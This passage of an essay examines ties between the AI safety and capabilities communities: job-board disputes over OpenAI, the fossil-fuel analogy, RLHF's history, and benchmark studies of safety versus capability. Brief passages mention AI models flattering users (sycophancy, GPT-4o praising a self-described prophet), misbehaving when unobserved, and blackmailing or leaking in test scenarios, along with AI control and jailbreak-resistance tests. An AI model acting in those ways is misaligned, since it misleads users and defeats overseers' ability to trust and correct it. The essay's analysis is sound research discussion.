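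Raemon (2024), who writes on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, went further in July 2024. In *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, he asked 80,000 Hours to remove every OpenAI job and wanted other groups to drop the company too, for instance from the organisation fair at the EA Global conference. He wrote that OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to its superalignment team, which worked on controlling superintelligence. According to him, the company gave the team nowhere near that much and disbanded it when its leader left. He also cited agreements that stopped former staff from criticising the company, and a former board member's account of Sam Altman misleading the board. Two waves of alignment researchers had already left OpenAI. Raemon concluded that a few skilled people with a clear plan might still do good there, but that a public job board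 was the wrong way to find them.

Conor Barnes, who runs the board, agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative and said he had lost confidence that it would put safety first. But he did not see a listing as an endorsement of the employer, and he had already cut the OpenAI listings down to information security and direct safety work. He argued that even a reckless company doesn't want competitors to steal its models, and that the world is better off if nobody steals them.

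Raemon set aside the security jobs and asked how Barnes would notice if a job called "alignment" was really something else. Much of one advertisement for an alignment researcher described ordinary machine learning work, and Raemon gave a 60% chance that it was a capabilities job with a token mention of safety. Barnes relied on the teams' descriptions, which he did not expect to be outright lies. He said he would reconsider a team if it published no relevant safety research within about a year or made its stated goal less focused on safety. Raemon replied that a company that had broken a written promise about computing power no longer deserved to have its descriptions believed.

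Anyone can apply Barnes's test by reading what a team publishes. It would identify a team that does no safety research, but not a team whose safety research mainly helps the company sell its models, which was one of Ellen's worries. His other claim, that a listing isn't an endorsement, depends on what readers think. One commenter told him that people who trusted 80,000 Hours would see an OpenAI job there and conclude that OpenAI was a good place to work, whatever the staff intended.

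The campaign did not get OpenAI removed from the 80,000 Hours job board. In November 2026 the board listed 28 jobs at OpenAI, 28 at Google DeepMind and 39 at Anthropic, and marked all three companies "AI safety, policy & security roles only". Effective Altruism's separate *Opportunities Board* has also advertised a job on OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tracks catastrophic risks, at $325,000 a year. But 80,000 Hours no longer lists the ordinary lab jobs that Benjamin defended. Raemon was not responsible for the whole change, because Barnes had tightened the OpenAI listings after bad news about the company the month before.

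### From withheld praise to protest

Raemon wanted to put pressure on OpenAI while keeping intellectual and diplomatic relations with it. He also wanted to give the company some way to regain its standing, though he thought an apology from Altman would be worth little. Others have wanted to pressure individuals. In 2022 a forum poster asked why effective altruist gatherings were full of capabilities researchers and AI salespeople when so many members thought advancing AI was about the worst thing a person could do. The poster thought there was a strong argument for ostracising them, as the community might ostracise a lobbyist for nuclear weapons.

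One reply proposed a compromise modeled on a cryptocurrency venture group whose members promise to give away everything they make beyond $2 million after tax. Capabilities researchers could make similarly specific promises in advance, and the community would be friendly to those who did. The writer admitted it was less obvious what an AI researcher should promise.

The proposals differ in severity and in whom they cover:

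| Form of pressure | Who defends it | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding praise | Ellen; Raemon, for OpenAI | Ellen: all three labs, safety staff included. Raemon: the company's good standing, more than any employee's |
| Open criticism | Grace, as one option; a forum member who tells capabilities researchers their work is harmful but stays cordial | Grace: anyone who advances AI, including funders. The forum member: capabilities staff |
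| Refusing to recruit | Ellen; Raemon; 80,000 Hours, in part | Ellen: all lab jobs. Raemon: all OpenAI jobs. 80,000 Hours: lab jobs outside safety, policy and security |
| Exclusion from events | Raemon; the 2022 forum poster | Raemon: OpenAI's place at recruitment fairs. The poster: capabilities and sales staff, but not safety staff |
| Stigma | Miller; others who would limit it | Miller: everyone at the labs, safety staff included. Others: people who build frontier systems |
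| Protest | Critch, if peaceful; a forum member who has joined several outside the companies | The company, whatever jobs its staff do |

One person who argued against the 2022 poster's call for ostracism did so on the grounds that capabilities work was among the best ways to gain skills. Four years later, he wrote that the poster had been much closer to the truth. But he now thought both of them should have asked whether anyone could distinguish alignment research from capabilities research clearly enough to know whom to ostracise.

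### Punishing the wrong people

Most of these measures hurt only people who care what the safety community thinks of them. A capabilities researcher who has never heard of effective altruism loses nothing if its members stop socializing with him. The people who are hurt may have joined a lab because they were worried about the danger. In a discussion that had turned to whether the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann was evil, an alignment researcher at OpenAI told Miller's supporters that he worked on alignment because he took the risk very seriously. He said he was open to talking with people who disagreed, but that Nazi comparisons did not make him want to talk to the people who made them.

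Defenders of pressure reply that disapproval works best on people who care about it. One participant in the 2022 discussion credited his veganism to social pressure from people he admired, and saw no reason why the same people shouldn't influence careers in AI. On this view, pressure falls on those closest to the community because they are the ones it can move. But this is also why Alexander expects pressure to do harm, since the people it moves are the careful ones.

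The moral reply is that safety staff are fair targets. If Ellen is right, their work makes dangerous products easier to sell and their names make the company look responsible, so they contribute to the harm whatever they intend. Miller would add that high pay has helped them ignore their doubts. Someone who holds this view need not show that shaming a safety researcher will slow AI down, because the aim is to stop treating complicity as a respectable career.

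This reply assumes something that safety staff dispute. SMARTmania quotes Nanda as saying that he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risks. If he is right about his work, the charge of complicity fails on Ellen's own terms, because Ellen objected that such work does more harm than good. A critic could instead hold that some acts are wrong whatever good they do, and one commenter said that most people at the big AI companies were doing things of that kind. On that view, it doesn't matter whether Nanda's research works, but the critic has to explain why helping to make a dangerous system safer is such an act, and not only building it.

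One commenter who supported stigma and had protested outside the companies was still reluctant to call lab staff evil. The commenter reasoned that anyone who did so and was wrong would have helped drive a person out of decent society, and would owe them far more than an apology.

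## How far the fossil fuel comparison holds

Alexander thinks of safety and capabilities people as allies, and Miller wants them to be opponents. Both treat them as two groups with different aims. A third view is that they are one community because they want the same thing, which would explain why they socialize.

### One future, two estimates of the danger

In the spring of 2023, Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, argued in *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a reply to Alexander, that safety and capabilities researchers are philosophically much closer to each other than oil companies and environmentalists are. Both groups of researchers believe that humanity's long-term goal should be a technological utopia and that AGI is the most useful tool for building it. They disagree mainly about how hard it will be to align AGI with human values.

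Heninger pointed out that people outside the community could reject any part of this. They might think that humanity shouldn't have long-term goals, that its goals shouldn't be utopian, that the main obstacles to a good future are social rather than technological, or that AGI isn't the best way to get there. He thought that safety and capabilities researchers tended to answer these questions the same way, and that safety researchers' futurism was, if anything, more extreme. He cited an essay by Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of MIRI whose title calls superintelligent AI "necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient". This is good evidence for his claim, because people at MIRI are among the most frightened of AI. Heninger himself wanted a utopia, with some caution, but did not think AGI was the best route to it.

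He then wrote a matching belief about energy, which was that society should have abundant energy and that fossil fuels are the most useful way to get it. Oil companies accept all of this. Degrowth environmentalists reject the goal of abundance and want less economic activity. Alternative energy environmentalists want abundance but want it to come from renewables, nuclear power or newer technologies such as fusion. Clean fossil fuel environmentalists accept that fossil fuels will matter and try to reduce the damage, for instance by scrubbing sulphur from coal smoke, building pipelines that spill less, or capturing carbon. (One reader objected that Heninger had misunderstood degrowth, because its researchers are acutely aware of the costs he thought they overlooked.)

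Heninger compared safety researchers to clean fossil fuel environmentalists. He wouldn't be surprised if those environmentalists went to parties with oil executives, or if someone who had worked on pipeline safety went on to found a fracking company. Alexander's imaginary community sounds absurd because most environmentalists are not like this. Heninger thought AI lacked an equivalent of the alternative energy environmentalists, people who care about long-term progress but refuse to accept that AGI is inevitable. For each goal, such as curing diseases, extending life or settling space, they would ask whether building AGI to solve the problem was really better than working on it directly.

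This explains the friendships better than a list of shared employers does, but Heninger offered no survey of what either group wants. His description fits the founders of the labs and the early rationalists well. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI development indefinitely, hopes that people with enhanced intelligence will eventually build superintelligence safely. The description fits less well as the safety movement grows, because people can want to stay alive without wanting a technological utopia. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in 2026, profiles John Sherman, who spent decades in television and video and knew nothing about AI until he read an article by Yudkowsky in 2023. He now tries to reach parents and people who live near data centres, few of whom are likely to dream of settling space.

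### Critics who see a single camp

Heninger sympathised with much of the shared belief, but Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres do not. In 2024 they argued that the goal of building AGI came out of a group of overlapping movements, including transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism, which they traced to twentieth-century eugenics. They called the group TESCREAL, from the movements' initials. In their account, the people racing to build AGI and the people warning that it will kill everyone belong to the same tradition.

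Other critics also see similarities between the people who warn about AI and the people who promote it. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) called those who warn of extinction some of the industry's biggest champions. An essay published by the Social Science Research Council notes that AI optimists and "doomers" both expect the Singularity, the moment when machines surpass human intelligence, but disagree about whether it will lead to utopia or disaster. The essay concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of ancient anxieties.

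That conclusion doesn't follow from the resemblance. Where a belief came from has little bearing on whether it is true, and two groups can share a forecast while only one of them is right about the danger. The critics have a stronger case that the safety community is close-knit. Crooked Timber's *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* (2023) examined what AI safety funders paid for and found a "tightly networked series of communities" that included web forums and career advisers. But this is weaker evidence that capabilities researchers share the safety community's ideals.

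The critics' position may also affect where they see the dividing line. The Future of Life Institute's March 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments drew over 30,000 signatures and sharp criticism from many people who work on AI policy. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the quarrel as part of a growing conflict between people most concerned about AI's existing social effects and those most concerned about the possible risks of powerful future systems. To people in the first group, the labs and the safety community can easily look like one side, because both talk so much about systems that don't exist yet.

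Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies industrial economics, focuses more on results than on ideology. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), he accused the people who feared superintelligence of inspiring, funding and staffing the companies trying to build it. He wrote that Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, had donated to the institute that became MIRI and met DeepMind's founder at one of its events. He also wrote that Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference and co-founded OpenAI months later, and that from 2015 effective altruist leaders invited the heads of AI labs to speak and recruit at their conferences.

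Landau-Taylor said people had foreseen this. In 2013 he asked two leading rationalists, including the head of MIRI at the time, whether publicising the danger might inspire others to build the technology. He recalled that both thought it entirely plausible and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the risk. He compared the outcome to environmentalists who opposed nuclear power and got coal plants instead. He expected campaigners to make the same mistake with governments. He thought that if they convinced the United States that AI is the key to the future, it would fund military research rather than stop the work, and rationalists would join the military labs.

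Landau-Taylor is persuasive that people worried about AI helped inspire the companies building it. Transformer also reports that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the fear of AI to a wide audience, partly motivated OpenAI's founding. It is much harder to show how far AI would have got without the worriers. Google didn't need to fear extinction to fund DeepMind's research, and language models turned out to be very profitable. Landau-Taylor sees no reason to expect superintelligence soon, so he accuses the worriers of failing by their own standards, not of dooming anyone.

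His case against slowing down is weaker. He argued that American institutions are in decline, so a delay could easily push the critical moment into a less competent period. But many people want a delay to allow more alignment research, which can accumulate even while governments get worse. In a forum discussion of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, one reader agreed that safety leaders had made poor decisions, such as trying to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI, but still saw value in going slower. This reader expected dangerous AI to cause plenty of damage short of extinction first, and thought slower development would give people time to respond and fix their mistakes. That argument will do little to reassure people who expect the first serious failure to cause extinction.

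Some people who worked in AI safety or climate activism have reached similar conclusions about the companies. In the discussion of Akash's post, a former climate activist who had organised a protest outside Exxon's offices wrote that the AI safety community had created the AGI race. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong."

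Transformer quotes Filan's remark from *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts. Euan McLean interviewed them between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked, among other things, what big mistakes the community had made. Supporting the leading AGI companies, and so feeding a race, was one of the most common themes. *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?* reports that three respondents thought the community was too cosy with the companies. McLean warned that his sample was not representative, that nobody from MIRI was available for interview, and that the other respondents did not necessarily disagree, since not every topic came up in every interview. The interviews show that some insiders also make this criticism, but they can't be used to estimate how many do.

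### Where oil and AI differ

Whether Filan's joke should worry anyone depends partly on how much AI is like oil. One difference is that fossil fuels have substitutes. A power company can replace coal with wind or uranium, and its customers get the same electricity. Nothing else would provide everything that AGI's supporters hope for, which is why Heninger had to break those hopes into separate goals. Someone who wants to cure a disease can fund medical research instead, but there is no safer substitute for a machine that can do any intellectual job. Still, environmentalists opposed oil long before they could offer a cheap replacement. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *There Are No Villains in Climate Change*, there were very few economically viable alternatives to fossil fuels until recently. Companies don't necessarily switch when alternatives appear. Grist's *How do fossil fuel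 companies have so much power?* reports that BP and Chevron abandoned their renewables ventures when these weren't immediately profitable.

AI is also less entrenched than fossil fuels. One reader of *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* thought the world now depends on energy so heavily that cutting its use would kill billions of people. But he thought that if people had understood the danger at the start of the industrial revolution, they could have used fossil fuels only as a stepping stone to something better, and suffered less overall. In his view, AI was still much closer to that early stage. This argument was more convincing in 2023 than it is now, because companies have since built AI into far more of their work. But it is still easier to imagine stopping AI's growth than oil's, because a country that stopped training more powerful models could keep using the ones it had, whereas a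 country that stopped pumping oil would soon run out of petrol.

AI companies are also easier to influence than oil companies because of who owns them. The Breakthrough Institute says that governments control 14 of the 20 largest oil and gas companies, while private companies run the best-known AI labs and have to compete for staff and customers. If Landau-Taylor is right that the US government would respond to the warnings by taking over AI research, this advantage would disappear and AI would more closely resemble the oil industry.

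Safety work is part of the product much more often in AI than in oil. Drivers gain nothing from petrol whose producer captured some carbon, so carbon capture is mostly a cost. Much AI safety work, like safety work in aviation, also makes the product easier to sell. The overlap between safety and capabilities research is therefore less suspicious than it would be at an oil company, except for work on rare or hidden dangers, which is more like carbon capture.

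Filan's remark is about the founders, whose stated motives differ sharply between the two industries. John D. Rockefeller did not found the company that became Exxon to keep careless people from controlling oil. Some AI founders did give safety as a reason for starting their companies, so outsiders can hold them to their own standard. But the companies can also answer criticism by pointing to their good intentions.

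The harm is different too. Burning oil damages the climate even when everything works as intended. The AI catastrophe that safety researchers fear most would come from a system that doesn't do what its builders wanted, so good enough research could in principle remove the danger and keep the product. If alignment can be solved in time, safety researchers have a better reason to work with AI companies than environmentalists who favor clean fossil fuels have to work with oil companies. The two halves of the community that Heninger describes disagree about whether it can.

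Climate change is also much more certain. Scientists can measure the warming, but the 5% or 10% chance of disaster that the median researcher gave in the AI Impacts surveys is a guess. People are easier to shame for damage that anyone can see than for a 5% chance of damage. Still, if the disaster killed everyone, a 5% chance would amount to about 400 million expected deaths, so the uncertainty is a much better reason to doubt that a campaign would catch on than to doubt that the danger matters.

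### How separate oil and climate science were

Alexander's joke works because readers picture Greenpeace and Exxon on opposite sides. That picture is fair enough for activists but much less accurate for scientists and officials. Exxon's own climate scientists warned its managers about global warming around 1980. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, in a comparison of Big Tech with the oil industry, describes an industry-led Smoke and Fumes Committee that shaped research agendas in the twentieth century. It also says the industry funded economists whose reports influenced America's withdrawals from the Paris climate agreement, and that over 5,000 fossil fuel lobbyists attended UN climate summits between 2021 and 2024. Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway's *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) is about a handful of scientists who obscured the truth about tobacco smoke and global warming.

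The head of Abu Dhabi's national oil company presided over the 2023 UN climate summit. According to Outside Chance's *The urgent necessity of asset stranding*, a review of the book *Overshoot*, his company was planning at the time to invest more than $1 billion a month in oil and gas projects until 2030.

There has long been a fossil fuel community of sorts, made up of companies, researchers and officials, with most of the activists outside it. Its history is not encouraging for people who want to stay close to the AI labs. Exxon's own staff warned its managers about climate change, but the company kept selling oil, and much of the industry's contact with researchers and officials helped it delay action. However, oil companies spread doubt about the danger of their product, while the heads of several AI labs have publicly warned about theirs, so staying close to the labs could turn out differently.

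The activists who kept their distance built a mass movement. Transformer notes that climate campaigners took their cause from worried scientists to the whole world without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives, and gives this as a reason not to fear a popular movement about AI. It made the point after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in April 2026. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted in the online chat of the campaign group PauseAI, which condemned the attack. The precedent may not fully apply, because climate change is gradual and has many causes. A person who believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone may be more tempted to attack one of them.

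Climate scientists' distance from the fossil fuel companies has not solved the problem either. David Krueger, one of the experts McLean interviewed, said that scientists had agreed about climate change for 40 or 50 years but that the world was still not taking effective, coordinated action.

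## Whether research can be sorted into safety and capabilities

Anyone who wants to shun capabilities research, or just keep it off a job board, must be able to recognise it. 80,000 Hours relies on what the labs' teams say they do, and Raemon doubted that OpenAI's descriptions were true. Even if every lab were honest, sorting the research would still be a problem, because one piece of research can make a model both safer and more capable, and the people who do it may not know which effect will be larger.

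### Why the words fit systems better than research

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argued in *Defining alignment research* (2024) that "alignment" and "capabilities" are mainly useful as descriptions of AI systems. A system's capabilities are what it can do, and its alignment depends on the goals it pursues. A very capable system might pursue goals that nobody wanted. Ngo saw three problems with classifying research in the same way, by whether it helps to make systems more aligned or more capable.

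Research is hard to sort into safety and capabilities partly because people are bad at predicting what it will lead to. Physicists who studied the motions of the stars ended up with laws for objects on Earth, and Darwin's work on barnacles and finches led him to principles about all living things. Ngo expected big discoveries about neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, to be as widely useful. He also listed alignment work that is dual-use, meaning that it had also advanced capabilities or plausibly would. RLHF makes language models more obedient and better at completing tasks. AI critics can catch a model's misbehaviour and improve its training data. In one experiment they found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that had passed as flawless. Methods for drawing out what a model knows but doesn't reveal might let people use what AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting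 the shapes of proteins, has learned about protein folding. MIRI kept its own theoretical research secret because it thought the results might speed up AI.

Researchers may also disagree about whether a project helps even if they agree about everything it will do. The harder someone thinks alignment is, the more likely they are to see most existing research as useless or harmful, as Eliezer Yudkowsky does. Paul Christiano has defended RLHF, which he helped invent.

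Ngo also argued that most machine learning research is neither safety nor capabilities research. This work, which he called applications research, improves performance on fairly narrow tasks, often for a company's products, and is unlikely to carry over to much else. Counting all of it as capabilities research makes the safety community look more outnumbered than it is. That matters for the argument about recruits, which relied on a large gap between the two fields, although safety would probably still be much smaller after a corrected count.

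A question on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Alignment and capabilities*, raised a more basic objection. If alignment means getting a system to do what its user intends, and the user of a chess program intends it to win, then a program that wins more often is better aligned as well as more capable. The two can still be told apart by what the program is trying to do. A weak program that tries to win has the right goal but too little skill, while a strong one that loses on purpose has the skill but the wrong goal. The same post gave a harder case. In 2018 researchers at OpenAI proposed debate, in which AI systems argue with each other in front of a judge, as a method of alignment, and their experiment also made image classification more accurate.

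### Sorting by aim, and Ngo's table

If effects are a poor guide, people could sort research by its purpose. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defines AI safety research as research aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems. The paper predicts that many safety researchers will accept this definition, but notes that the field often treats some research with that aim as marginal or as not safety research at all. A commenter on *Defining alignment research* would similarly count research as alignment research if its goals are primarily about how to make AIs aligned.

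Researchers' aims are a poor basis for sorting research because outsiders can't check them and sincere aims can justify almost anything. Dario Amodei had safety reasons for training larger language models at OpenAI, so by that standard GPT-3 would count at least partly as a safety project.

Ngo instead looked at how researchers work, and identified two habits that he thought made research valuable for preventing misalignment. The first is focusing on the worst case. Most machine learning research tries to improve a model's average performance, whereas alignment researchers worry about misbehaviour that may be very rare and may happen mainly when the model predicts that nobody will notice. Ngo compared this to computer security. Ideally, every programmer would build security in from the start, but in practice secure systems take special skills and usually appear only when a team makes security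 its main priority.

The second habit is trying to understand what happens inside a model. Ngo compared machine learning to psychology in the 1950s, when behaviourists described what people and animals did and refused to study their thoughts. Later work on animals and on language showed how much this left out. He thought researchers would similarly fail to predict an advanced AI from its behaviour alone, and called research on its internal reasoning "cognitivist". Combining the two habits gave him a table, with examples of each kind of research:

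| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineering** | Scaling | RLHF | Adversarial robustness |
| **Behaviourist science** | Optimisation science | Scalable oversight | AI control |
| **Cognitivist science** | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

Ngo defined capabilities research as research close to the top left corner and alignment research as research close to the bottom right, with everything else on a spectrum between them. Scaling, at the top left, means training larger models on more data. Agent foundations, at the bottom right, is the mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals, and MIRI is the organization best known for it. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise systems whose work people can't fully check, and AI control aims to stop a model from doing damage even if it tries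 to.

This is a better guide than the two labels because it lets people say that one project is nearer to alignment than another without pretending to know where either will lead. But Ngo admitted that he had placed each field subjectively, and work in the bottom right corner can still be dangerous. Agent foundations sits there, and MIRI kept that work secret for fear of advancing AI. A later reviewer of the essay agreed that research explaining how systems work can help capabilities too, but thought that shallower research was often enough to advance capabilities and unlikely to be enough to solve alignment. Somebody who wants progress on alignment therefore has reason to prefer the deeper kind, even if it is dual-use.

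### What RLHF was for, and what it did

Ngo put RLHF in the middle of the top row, and its history shows why it is hard to classify. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addressed the difficulty of specifying rewards. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise a numerical reward, which is easy to define in a game with a score. Nobody knows how to write down a reward for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, and a system trained on a rough substitute will often earn the reward without doing what people wanted.

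Their method learns the reward from people. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to give clips scores that predict these choices. If it gives the two clips total scores of *R*₁ and *R*₂, it predicts that the person will choose the first with probability

exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)).

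If two clips have equal scores, the person is predicted to be equally likely to choose either one. If one clip leads by a point, the person is predicted to choose it about 73% of the time. The system then trains to earn high scores from the reward model, while people continue to compare new clips. Because the reward model scores most of the behavior, people had to give feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions. Contractors needed between fifteen minutes and five hours to teach most of the games and simulated robot tasks, and about an hour to teach a backflip.

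"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017), by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind including Dario Amodei and Shane Legg, introduced reinforcement learning from human feedback in its modern form. On its first page, it gives both a capabilities reason and a safety reason for the work. The capabilities reason is that handling goals that are hard to specify would greatly expand the possible impact of reinforcement learning. The safety reason is that being able to tell systems what people actually want would be a significant step towards addressing worries about misalignment. Sorting research by aim therefore doesn't give a clear answer even for this paper.

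Five years later OpenAI's alignment team applied RLHF to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team hired 40 contractors to write good answers to a set of prompts and then rank answers from the models. It trained GPT-3 on the written answers, trained a reward model on the rankings, and used the reward model's scores for reinforcement learning. It called the result InstructGPT.

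The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, to GPT-3 with 175 billion. By their ratings, good training improved the model more than making it over a hundred times larger.

InstructGPT was also safer in some respects. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. On tasks that required answers based only on a supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when prompted to be respectful, but showed no significant improvement on tests of bias. At first the training made the model worse at some standard language tasks, a decline the team called an "alignment tax" and greatly reduced by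 mixing in some of the original kind of training.

The InstructGPT results fit two descriptions. A customer would say that InstructGPT could do more than GPT-3, while an alignment researcher might say that GPT-3 already had many of the same abilities and that InstructGPT used them when asked.

One of the best arguments for dual-use safety work is that companies lose little by adopting it. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that RLHF is commercially valuable, so nobody has to persuade companies to use it. They might not use a method that made models much safer but much less useful. But the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how companies now use RLHF for many goals beyond alignment, and how it can encourage sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. People like agreement, so training a model to please them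 can make it less honest. After an update in April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o praised a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet.

### Did RLHF speed up AI?

In January 2023, shortly after ChatGPT became famous, Christiano defended his work on RLHF. He had meant it as groundwork for harder methods, in which AI systems would help people judge answers too complicated to check alone, and he thought building the simple version was the way to find out where it failed. He guessed that his own contribution had brought powerful AI only days closer.

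A commenter in the LessWrong discussion objected that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and estimated that ChatGPT had caused the equivalent of $10 billion in extra investment in capabilities research. Another replied that RLHF had made only a modest difference. In this commenter's view, ChatGPT succeeded because it was an easy-to-use chat program that came out when the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become, and OpenAI could have got much the same effect by training it on good examples of dialogue.

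The two participants disagreed less than it first appeared. The objector put total AI investment at between $200 billion and $500 billion, which made $10 billion an increase of 2–5%. The other participant accepted that, and guessed that AGI would arrive one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. The objector still thought this money did perhaps three to five times as much to hasten AGI as ordinary AI investment, and that ChatGPT might have made the race between companies much worse.

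Some evidence from the products favours the objector, who said Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, was too erratic to be economically viable. The objector believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, but that belief rested on another forum member's guess. OpenAI had released two models in its GPT-3 line, one trained mainly on examples and the other with RLHF, and participants reported that the second was only modestly better. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI may also have changed the training data.

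These numbers are guesses by people with a stake in the answer. They can't establish whether RLHF was a mistake, but they show how much that judgment depends on what would have happened otherwise. If other researchers would soon have invented RLHF to make better products, the safety researchers who developed it first did little to speed up AI, but they also deserve less credit for its benefits.

### A stricter definition of alignment

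Some people reply that the line between safety and capabilities research looks blurred only because researchers use the word "alignment" too broadly. If it meant only methods that will still work on systems smarter than their overseers, it would exclude teaching a chatbot to follow instructions and most of what makes a product pleasant to use. The reviewer of Ngo's essay made a related distinction between fragile methods, which are good enough if people can fix each failure after it happens, and robust methods, which are needed when even one failure would be unacceptable.

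RLHF is fragile because it depends on people recognising good behaviour, and people can't reliably judge plans they don't understand. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* lists very high capabilities as a condition under which RLHF fails. Christiano himself never thought the basic version would be enough.

The stricter definition works well for deciding what has been solved, and it would stop a company from presenting a polite chatbot as evidence that superintelligence will be safe. It is much less useful for sorting current research, because nobody has a superintelligence to test methods on, and researchers disagree about which methods would work on one. Christiano thought that RLHF led towards methods that might work, but someone who thinks such methods are hopeless will call the same research capabilities work.

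### Attempts to measure the overlap

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) distrusted this kind of argument, and in *Safetywashing* they tried to measure how much safety and capabilities overlap in benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. If scores on a safety benchmark rise whenever models become more capable, a company can train a bigger model and announce progress on safety.

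They ran 26 chat models on capabilities benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, so they used it as each model's general capabilities score. Finally, they ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the order is the same, and −100% means it is reversed. They arranged every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model, and counted a correlation below 40% as low. For comparison, the capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation with one another of 67.5%.

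| What the safety benchmark tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Hard science questions used to study scalable oversight (GPQA) | 77.7% |
| Whether people prefer the model's answers (Chatbot Arena) | 62.1% |
| Knowing how likely its answers are to be right (RMS calibration error) | 20.1% |
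| Resisting prompts people wrote to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Not echoing the user's opinions (Sycophancy) | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge that could help with biological weapons (WMDP) | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the benchmarks largely tracked capabilities and the computing power used in training. They recommended that safety researchers concentrate on problems that bigger models won't fix by themselves. They also described how capabilities work gets labeled as safety research. Sometimes a company wants good publicity or a researcher wants a safety grant, and sometimes people assume that whatever a safety team publishes is safety research.

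The choice of metric can determine whether a benchmark seems to measure safety or capabilities. RMS calibration error and the Brier score both measure how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, but their correlations with general capabilities were 20.1% and 95.5%. The Brier score's correlation was higher because its formula also rewards a model for being right more often. A team using it to compare models could sincerely believe it was measuring calibration while mostly measuring accuracy.

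Still, Ren and colleagues studied benchmarks, and a correlation across models doesn't show what a particular piece of research did. TruthfulQA scores, for example, mostly follow capabilities when researchers compare different models. But Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with a GPT-3 of the same design, so the improvement came from RLHF, not size. Ren and colleagues knew that researchers could hold the model constant, but expected people to ignore this remedy once a benchmark became popular. Their models are also old by now, since the strongest dated from early 2024.

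Newer measurements mostly separate safety from capabilities more clearly. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that use tools and act on a user's behalf. Among models released in 2024 and 2025, scores on two tests of knowledge had a 60% correlation with success at simulated customer-service tasks, but only an 8% correlation with refusing harmful requests under attack. The correlation between knowledge scores and avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −44%, so more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse. In a larger sample of about 40 models, the last two correlations were 34% and −16%. Models from different companies could have similar knowledge but differ a good deal in safety, which suggests that what a developer does matters, though the study couldn't establish the cause.

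These figures also need caution. Wang and colleagues are independent researchers who call their analyses exploratory, and they caught an error of this kind in their own work. With seven models, they seemed to have found a strong trade-off between two safety skills, recognising harmless behaviour and refusing harmful tasks, but it vanished when they used 18 models. On one benchmark, they found that a program that always answered "unsafe" would beat five real models, so a high safety score isn't necessarily good evidence that a model is safe.

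Other recent results also suggest that more capable models are not necessarily safer. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared models' user ratings with how readily they choose dangerous actions, and found only a weak relationship. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tested 15 models on scenarios about human rights. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. The subject is narrow and the difference in harm is negligible, but the more capable model was clearly no safer on this test.

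All this supports Ngo's view that "safety" and "capabilities" describe systems well. People can measure a model's abilities and its behavior separately and get different results. But these measurements don't divide research into the same two categories, because one method can change both results, as RLHF did.

### What alignment researchers think

AE Studio, a group that works on neglected approaches to alignment, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that they generally disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals. They also disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that has some probability of advancing capabilities. But when AE Studio asked them to predict the community's answers, they predicted the opposite.

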